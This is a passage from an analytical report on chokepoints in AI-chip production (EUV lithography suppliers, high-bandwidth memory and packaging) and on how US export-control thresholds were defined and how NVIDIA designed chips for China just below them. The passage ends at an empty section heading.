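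A rival could try to avoid the problem by using fewer mirrors. Shintake proposes a machine with four, which would let through 18 percent of the light and expose 100 wafers an hour with only a 20-watt source. Its resolution would be 24 nanometres, worse than that of ASML's EUV machines but much finer than immersion DUV can achieve in one exposure. The design rests on computer simulations, and it would still need mirrors of the same quality. If it worked, a weak light source would matter much less than in a copy of ASML's machine.

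### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys several of its most difficult parts. Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, has supplied the optics for every ASML lithography system since the late 1980s. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that strikes the tin. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company in San Diego that ASML bought to speed up the source's development. Chipmakers also need masks and resist to use the machine, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of both.

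| Supplier | Country | Product | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Zeiss SMT | Germany | Mirrors | All new EUV machines, and in time some repairs |
| Trumpf | Germany | Drive laser | All new EUV machines, and in time some repairs |
| Cymer, part of ASML | United States | Light source | All new EUV machines, and in time some repairs |
| Hoya and AGC | Japan | Mask blanks, the mirrors from which masks are made | New chip designs, if both refused |
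| JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm | Japan | Resist | Most EUV chip production within months, if all refused |
| Lasertec | Japan | Tools that inspect masks with EUV light | Expansion of mask production; existing tools would keep working |

Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer could each stop production of new EUV machines on their own, because ASML has no ready substitute for any of them. Most of the Japanese companies could not do this alone, but the Japanese government could have a large effect by directing all of them at once.

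Germany and the United States could therefore block an EUV sale as well as the Netherlands, Germany through Zeiss or Trumpf and the United States through Cymer. But if Germany stopped exporting mirrors, it would cut off every buyer, including TSMC and Samsung. To block sales to only one buyer, it would have to supply the mirrors on condition that ASML did not send them to that buyer. This is a good reason to include Germany in a group, as CoCom 2.0 does and Belfield's minimum list doesn't.

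The Dutch, German and American governments can each veto a sale of EUV machines. This makes a denial regime easier to enforce but a safety-conditioned regime harder to run, because a buyer that met every condition would still need all three governments to allow the sale before it could receive what it was promised.

### Advanced chips without EUV

A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer patterns by multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the chipmaker prints every second line and then prints the missing ones in between. Another version, self-aligned patterning, needs fewer exposures. The chipmaker coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line itself, which leaves two narrower lines. Repeating the process produces four.

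SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses this method for its most advanced process, N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip by measuring the chip's structure. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis also took the chip apart and found a pitch of 32.5 nanometres. By the formula, doubling the lines from one immersion exposure brings the pitch down from 71 nanometres to about 36 at best, so SMIC had to quadruple them.

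N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV for some layers. Density doesn't guarantee performance, however, and the main core of the Kirin 9030 Pro does about as much work per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021. TechInsights also found that N+3 remained well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung, which have both since moved on to finer ones.

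Each extra step takes time and can misalign a layer or introduce a defect. These errors lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges". The available yield estimates are weak and probably out of date. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* cites an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who in June 2025 put the yield of a similar SMIC process, then on a pilot line, below 20 percent. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* repeats an unnamed analyst's estimate of 3,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield, and says most foundries want at least 70 percent before starting mass production.

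If those figures were right, SMIC would need three and a half times as many wafers as a foundry with a 70 percent yield to make the same number of working chips, so its 3,000 wafers would produce no more working chips than about 860 of the other foundry's. The yield has probably improved since then, because Huawei sells phones with chips made using the process. But a high yield is harder to achieve for AI processors, which are much larger than phone chips, so a single defect ruins more silicon.

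Solid evidence on cost is just as scarce. The closest figure in Fomenkov's presentation is ASML's forecast that its future High-NA machines would cut costs by more than half compared with multi-patterning and finish the critical layers three to six times faster. ASML was selling those machines, and its forecast is not a measurement of SMIC's factories. It suggests that multi-patterning is much more expensive, but a government that values independence can pay the extra cost.

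The ban on EUV sales has made China's advanced chips scarcer and more expensive, but China can still make them. SMIC can produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips with DUV machines, and a developer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them and more electricity. The gap between Huawei's output and NVIDIA's is not due to lithography alone, since Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory.

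### China's own machines

Chinese chipmakers have a large stock of imported equipment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories.

China has also begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, had started production and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the current output of five a year with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Even at 20 a year, China would need about 15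 years to replace the 300 immersion DUV machines it has.

Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If China needs German lenses for its best DUV machine, it probably isn't close to making EUV mirrors in quantity.

The EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The prototype used parts salvaged from older ASML machines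 and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Its main weakness was its optics, because the team struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. As of August 2026, James still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

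The same month, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex demonstrated an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90 percent of its components are domestic and that the company expects to bring it to market in three to five years. If the figure can be compared directly with ASML's 600 watts, the source is about 40 times weaker. In a machine like ASML's, it might expose about six wafers an hour, compared with about 220 for ASML's machines today.

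*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean specialists doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggests that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. That motive is a reason to discount the public announcements, but not the Shenzhen prototype, which China kept secret.

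The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a prototype that makes a few working chips is very different from a machine that runs reliably in a factory. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers were running wafers on early machines by 2011, but commercial chips did not appear until 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works, and it has hired people who helped build it. If it makes its first chips in 2030 and then needs half the eight years that ASML's customers took, it would begin volume production around 2034. This rough estimate suggests that the lever will probably last into the 2030s but may not last much beyond them.

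Smuggling is unlikely to shorten that time by much. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly raised concerns that EUV technology had already reached China. ASML told Bloomberg, in a statement carried by Techzine, that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any part specially designed for one. Liu's *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (2026) explains that some in the industry ridiculed the suspicion because a machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels by cargo plane, and needs extensive installation and calibration. *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in mainland China. A few hundred enormous machines are far easier to track than millions of chips, though the Shenzhen project shows that individual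 parts can still leak.

### Servicing and spare parts

Lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and skilled maintenance, so a supplier keeps some power over them after the sale, and considerable power over EUV machines. In an EUV source, tin debris gradually dirties the collector mirror despite a protective flow of gas. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that a source typically runs for well over a year before the mirror needs replacing. According to Fomenkov, EUV sources at customers' factories were available only a little over 85 percent of the time in 2019, even with ASML's support. Without this support, a factory's output would probably fall within a year or two, unless it had stockpiled parts.

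This partly answers a worry behind the draft superintelligence agreement, that a country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then leave. If those were EUV machines, the suppliers could respond by withholding collector mirrors and engineers. The country would still have time to make more chips, but it could not count on using the machines for their full working lives.

Servicing gives suppliers less power over the DUV machines in China, because these are simpler and Chinese engineers know them well. In April 2024, the United States was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that China had bought before the Dutch controls took effect (Fortune, 2024). The pending MATCH Act would cut off maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML's machines in China.

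ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, opposes such a ban. At a forum in November 2026, he argued that Chinese factories would keep running without ASML's engineers because other technicians would soon take over, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* (2026). IO+ puts the service revenue ASML could lose at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and its total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. Apart from ASML's interests, critics of the bill also warn that Chinese companies could take the machines apart and copy them.

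Supporters of a ban reply that China will do this anyway. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and drive ASML out of the market. Aishengna's and Huawei's efforts support this view, because they began while ASML was still servicing its machines in China. If China is already trying as hard as it can, continued servicing won't make it stop, but servicing could still reduce the number of Chinese factories willing to risk an untested domestic machine.

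A ban on servicing would probably disrupt production of advanced chips the most. Multi-patterning requires successive patterns to line up within a few nanometres, so a machine slightly out of adjustment may be useless for making AI processors but still good enough for car chips. This makes a ban more targeted than it first appears. Its effect would fade as Chinese technicians learned to service the machines themselves, and the suppliers couldn't regain that leverage by offering to resume servicing.

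Servicing also gives suppliers information. Fouquet says ASML knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, and warns that a ban would make the company lose track of the DUV machines in China. A safety-conditioned regime could make maintenance depend on continued compliance and let inspectors use the service records to estimate how many wafers a factory had processed. ASML's customers would probably resist sharing these records, which could reveal their production volumes to competitors.

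## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as levers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), as well as lithography, limits Huawei's supply of AI processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in the company's output. Every AI processor needs several stacks of HBM, so a refusal to sell it, unlike a refusal to sell lithography machines, takes effect as soon as the buyer's stock runs out.

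### Why an AI chip waits for data

When a language model answers a user, the processor reads the model's weights from memory and does a multiplication and an addition with each one. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes, so it has time for almost 300 operations per byte. A model serving one user needs about one operation per byte if each weight is two bytes, so the processor's arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 percent of the time, waiting for data. Serving hundreds of users together helps because the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them, but every extra conversation adds more data to read.

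Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. An ordinary DDR5 module has 64 wires. At 6.4 billion bits a second per wire, it delivers about 51 gigabytes a second. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has 1,024 wires and delivers about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). HBM4 doubles the number of wires to 2,048.

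A model with 200 billion one-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes. NVIDIA's Rubin processor has eight stacks of HBM4. If each stack runs at the 2.8 terabytes a second of Micron's, the processor gets 22.4 terabytes a second and can read the whole model once in about 9 milliseconds. With eight modules of ordinary memory, it would need about half a second.

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it uses all its weights for each token, the HBM version can give a single user at most about 110 tokens a second, and the version with ordinary memory only two. Many recent models use a fraction of their weights for each token, which speeds up both versions but leaves the HBM version about 55 times faster.

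### How stacking and packaging work

Manufacturers fit many wires into a stack of memory dies by running them vertically. They etch thousands of small holes through each die, fill them with copper and grind the die thin. Then they stack eight, twelve or more dies and join them under heat with tiny solder bumps. The copper connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data a fraction of a millimetre instead of several centimetres across a circuit board.

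In a stack of memory chips, one bad layer can ruin the rest. If each bond succeeded 97 percent of the time, about 78 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 69 percent of twelve-layer ones.

The wires then have to reach the processor, and an ordinary circuit board can't hold that many so close together. The packager therefore places memory and processor side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that contains wiring and usually no transistors. In its "chip on wafer on substrate" process, TSMC mounts the processors and memory stacks on a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer into pieces, and fixes each piece to a substrate, the small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. In some versions, TSMC replaces the single large interposer with small silicon bridges where the chips meet. With eight stacks of HBM4, the package has more than 16,000 data wires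 between memory and processor. A mistake during packaging can waste a finished processor and eight good stacks of memory.

### Do South Korea and Taiwan hold these steps?

People often describe memory as South Korea's chokepoint and packaging as Taiwan's, and the market shares partly support this. The HBM shares below are Counterpoint Research figures cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The shares of all DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, are TrendForce figures reported in 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

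| Company | Headquarters | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | South Korea | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | United States | 18% | 20.6% |

The two Korean companies together earn more than four-fifths of HBM revenue, but which of them leads may be changing. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). These figures are rough because Bernstein derived them from regional export statistics. UBS forecasts that in 2027 Samsung will ship 41 percent of the world's HBM by storage capacity and SK hynix 39 percent, leaving about a fifth for Micron and any new entrants. Which company leads matters little to a suppliers group, since the South Korean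 government can direct both.

Micron matters more because it is American, which means South Korea can't cut off a buyer alone. But many of its factories are abroad. It makes memory wafers in Japan and Taiwan, and it began building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in 2025. Washington can give the company orders, but those three governments could also stop exports from their own territory.

Micron might still be slow to replace Korean supplies. A processor designer has to test each supplier's memory before using it, which can take months even when the supplier is the market leader. 권 cites TrendForce's finding that a problem with data signals delayed customers' approval of SK hynix's HBM4 and pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026. A buyer that lost its Korean supplies would have to find a manufacturer with spare output and wait for similar tests.

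TSMC, the leading packager of AI chips, passes some of the work to SPIL and Amkor. It doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but analysts estimate it was around 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, roughly double that of a year earlier. Taiwan has a large lead in advanced packaging but not a monopoly, and some of the work is moving elsewhere. By Bernstein's count, 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia, presumably to packaging plants, since loose stacks of HBM have little other use.

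Both steps also depend on equipment and materials from other countries. Hanmi of South Korea, ASMPT of Singapore and Besi of the Netherlands make machines that bond dies together, and Disco of Japan makes the grinders that thin them. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, supplies nearly all the insulating film in the substrates under advanced processors. If Japan refused to sell that film, it could stop packaging almost anywhere within months, but it would also hurt makers of ordinary computer processors.

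Neither South Korea nor Taiwan can withhold its step in chip production on its own. South Korea also has a reason for caution, because Samsung and SK hynix both run memory factories in China.

### The American control of December 2024

The United States restricted HBM directly on 2 December 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers memory with a bandwidth density (the stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so it reaches the threshold at about 220 gigabytes a second. An HBM3E stack delivers more than five times that, and every type of HBM then in production exceeded the threshold. The Bureau chose density over total bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise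 avoid the control by using more stacks of a smaller size.

The rule applies to Samsung and SK hynix as well as Micron. The foreign direct product rule extends it to HBM made abroad, and the Bureau presumes that any chip's production involved at least one American tool. A Korean company therefore needs an American licence to ship HBM to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a company headquartered in one of them. The Bureau will normally refuse a licence if the customer is Chinese and grant one if the customer is a foreign company operating in China.

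The control has deliberate gaps. Manufacturers can send HBM with a density below 3.3, which covers only the oldest types, to a packaging plant in China without a licence if they deliver it directly and meet other conditions. At some plants, the manufacturer must take back the packaged chips and check that they contain as many stacks as it sent. It must report any unexplained difference of more than 1 percent to the Bureau.

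A larger gap is that the rule doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because other rules cover the finished chip. So NVIDIA could still supply Chinese customers with HBM inside its H20 processor, as long as the H20 was legal to sell.

The same rule also made it harder for China to manufacture HBM. American controls on chipmaking equipment had classed a DRAM factory as advanced if its circuits had a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. A factory could stay outside that definition and still pack in more memory by stacking dies. The new definition is based on memory density and memory cell size, so it includes factories that make HBM. Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, adds that the December package covered tools essential for making and packaging HBM, and put more than 140 Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers on the Entity List.

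Chinese companies stockpiled about 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the controls tightened, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so that is enough for about 1.4 million processors. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis projected Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend processors in 2025. At that rate, the stockpile would last about 21 months, until the autumn of 2026.

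This is only a rough guide, because Huawei didn't own all the stacks and had begun using them earlier. But CSIS similarly found that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). The purchases gave China perhaps two years. HBM suits stockpiling particularly well because it is small, valuable and easy to store.

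### China's own memory

The shortage was clear by the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported that the Chinese designers Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to expand production. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has even told some clients to find their own HBM.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has started to produce HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters' sources said that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Its yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. HardverFokusz.hu gives yields of about 30 percent for making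 the dies and 70 percent for stacking them. These figures imply an overall yield of about 21 percent and suggest that CXMT has more trouble making the dies than stacking them.

A manufacturer with a low yield can still produce a large number of HBM stacks. CXMT plans to devote about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). With dies of 110 square millimetres in eight-layer stacks, each wafer holds enough dies for about 70 stacks. Even at a yield of 20 percent, CXMT would produce around 10 million working stacks a year, nearly as many as China stockpiled before the controls.

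A blog reported that plan, and CXMT is still far from achieving it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. But the arithmetic suggests that China could relieve much of its shortage with poor technology if it used enough wafers.

Huawei separately designs its own HBM for the Ascend 950 series, and one version, the 950DT, has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, according to 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026). That is slightly more than the H100's. The Ascend 960, planned for early 2027, is supposed to reach 9.6 terabytes a second, which would be less than half of Rubin's bandwidth. Downing notes that Huawei hasn't named the source of its memory, so outsiders can't tell how much of it China can make without imports.

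Faisal (2026) reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Huawei is due to present a memory design at a leading chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers of silicon. Huawei bonds whole wafers together, copper to copper, without solder bumps. 中财网 cites analysts who think this avoids the need for advanced lithography, because the extra speed comes from denser connections instead of finer circuits. If they are right, controls on lithography machines would do little to stop Huawei from making it. But a manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't test the dies and throw out the bad ones first, as it could if it stacked separate dies. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer were good, only 59 percent of five-layer stacks would be.

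Packaging has held China back less. Chinese companies can make interposers with older lithography machines and already package Ascend processors, though Notebookcheck describes the 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and prone to thermal problems. Chinese toolmakers are developing equipment for assembling HBM, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warned that assembly could limit supply even if CXMT made good dies. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, may help because it has long experience bonding wafers and is moving into HBM assembly with local partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*.

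Estimates agree that memory limits Chinese chip output, but they are hard to compare. Notebookcheck reported that shortages of HBM and processor dies would limit Huawei to about a million 910C processors in 2026, each with roughly half the performance of an H100. Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and thinks China's own manufacturing won't grow fast enough to close the gap with NVIDIA by 2030. Neither source shows how many processors Huawei could make with unlimited memory. SMIC's yields would then probably become the main constraint, so supplying China with HBM would raise its output considerably but not bring it close to NVIDIA's.

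### What the shortage of 2026 changes

AI data centres have made every kind of memory scarce, including ordinary DRAM. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent in one quarter to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter* that SK hynix had an 80 percent operating margin in the same quarter and has long-term agreements with 14 major customers.

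In a shortage, export controls cost the seller much less than usual, because a manufacturer that can't ship an HBM stack to China can immediately sell it to someone else. When the control came out, The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* predicted that NVIDIA and AMD would benefit from the memory China couldn't buy. Korean companies can also use HBM capacity for other products. SK hynix switched some of it to ordinary memory while customers were still testing its HBM4. If Bernstein's estimates are right, HBM brings in only about an eighth of the two Korean companies' DRAM revenue, so they would lose little by giving up Chinese orders for it. A government that wants Seoul's agreement to a lasting control should therefore seek it while memory is scarce.

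The shortage is less helpful to a regime that makes supply conditional on safety, because it has to supply the buyers that comply. A country could pass the required laws and satisfy the inspectors, then find that American cloud companies had already reserved the memory for years ahead. Member governments might have to make manufacturers set aside some output for compliant states, and the manufacturers would want compensation because prices are so high.

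High prices also help new producers. Reuters' sources say that HBM obtained through unofficial channels can cost Chinese buyers several times the usual price, so CXMT can charge more than its foreign rivals and still find customers. This lets it sell HBM while it improves its process, even at a yield of 20 percent, which would normally ruin a memory maker.

CXMT's ordinary memory business helps to pay for this. The company had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and by Borecraft's figures it had roughly tripled its wafer capacity in the two years to the end of 2025. The controls on HBM do not reduce that income. Liang and Li report in *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* that the expansion is also giving Chinese suppliers of equipment and materials a rare opening. The shortage could therefore weaken the position of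 foreign toolmakers as well as foreign memory makers.

Ang (2026), in *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*, found experts split over whether the rise in CXMT's share price reflected a temporary shortage or a lasting shift towards Chinese chipmakers. Memory prices have always risen and fallen in cycles. If they fall, losing Chinese customers will start to hurt Samsung and SK hynix, and CXMT will find it harder to pay for its low yields without state help. But CXMT will still have the factories and experience it gained during the shortage, so the suppliers' position would be weaker and more expensive to defend.

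## How rules define a controlled chip and how chipmakers design around them

The third premise of the argument for a suppliers group is that its members can define the controlled goods in a way that chipmakers can't design around. Regulators try to do this by setting thresholds for measurable properties of a chip. Since October 2022, NVIDIA has twice responded to new American thresholds by designing chips for China that fell just below them. Both times, the US government restricted those chips too, but only after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them.

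### Total processing performance and performance density

American rules measure a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically do in a second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so an exporter can calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet figure by the number of bits. A chip listed at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one listed at 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

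Chips can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Multiplying the operation rate by the bit length cancels this out, so a chipmaker can't change the result much by advertising a different number format. If the results still differ between formats, the highest one counts.

The second measure is density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

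The performance density threshold is meant for small chips. If a designer cuts a large chip in half, each half has half the total processing performance (TPP) but the same density, which is TPP divided by area. The area includes only processor silicon with non-planar transistors, which modern manufacturing processes use. Otherwise, a designer could lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

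Since November 2023, the rules have put data-centre chips into two controlled categories:

- The stricter category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

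Under the 2023 rule, an exporter to China needed a licence for chips in the stricter category and could expect a refusal. For chips in the lower category, it could notify the Bureau and wait 25 days to see whether the Bureau objected. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 was in neither category, whatever its density.

### The A800 and H800

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, had no density test. It covered chips that reached 4,800 on an early form of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-transfer test excluded connections to the chip's working memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that it would normally refuse a licence for these chips.

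NVIDIA's A100, then its main AI chip, met both tests, with a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both, NVIDIA could avoid it by bringing either figure below its threshold. It made the A800, an A100 with the same computing power but a transfer rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similarly slowed version of the newer H100, whose rate was 900.

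Slower connections make training harder because developers split a large model among many chips, which constantly exchange results. But engineers can reorganise the work so the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained its v3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability.

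### The H20

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test and added a performance density test, which the Bureau said would "prevent technical workarounds". The A800 and H800 now exceeded the threshold on computing power alone. Within weeks, there were reports of three new NVIDIA data-centre chips for China.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Die area | Density | Position under the 2023 rule |
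|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Far above the 4,800 line |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Just below the TPP line of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 trillion | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Just below the density line of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 trillion | 1,544 | 294 mm² | 5.3 | Just below the TPP line of 1,600 |

Each of the three chips is within 4 percent of a different threshold, which is hard to explain as coincidence. The H20 has to stay out of both parts of the lower category. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 where one part starts, and its density is below the 3.2 where the other starts. NVIDIA achieved the low density by using a die as large as the H100's with about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. The rule did impose a cost, because this design wastes a lot of expensive silicon.

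NVIDIA made the same kind of adjustment to a gaming chip. The rule exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,285, and NVIDIA released a version for China, the RTX 4090D, that scored about 4,707.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

The H20 is weak at training, where computing power matters most. A developer would need nearly seven of them to replace one H100.

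Running a trained model depends more on memory bandwidth. The H20 can read 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it can produce text about 20 percent faster when a model serves one user at a time.

The H100 outperforms the H20 when serving many users at once. If each of the model's weights takes up two bytes and we ignore the data that each conversation adds, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 and is nearly seven times as fast at 300. Long conversations help the H20 because they add data to read.

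TPP does not include memory bandwidth, and neither did the interconnect test it was paired with in 2022. NVIDIA could therefore give the H20 faster memory than the H100 without bringing it any closer to a threshold. The separate controls on high-bandwidth memory didn't cover the H20 either. This gap became more serious as developers shifted computing power from training models to running them.

### From the H20 to the H200

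On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The 2022 rule lets the Bureau impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly, so the government didn't have to write a new threshold. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

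The US government changed its mind in July and said it would grant licences. In August, NVIDIA agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese authorities had begun to question NVIDIA about alleged security risks in the chip, and they discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025, President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and almost seven times that of the H20.

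The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time the government seems to have set the limit to fit existing products.

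The United States collects its 25 percent fee on H200 sales to China as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and the Bureau would still expect to refuse a shipment sent straight from Taiwan to China. The chips therefore go through the United States, where they are taxed and an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports. CEPA points out that Washington allowed these sales while asking its partners to coordinate their own controls.

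Two conditions in the January rule make it harder to design a chip to fall just under the threshold. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule, which excludes anything designed afterwards. And the total computing power of all units of that model sold to China can't exceed half the total that American customers have received. A chip made only for China, like the H20, has no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

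### Where sales stand

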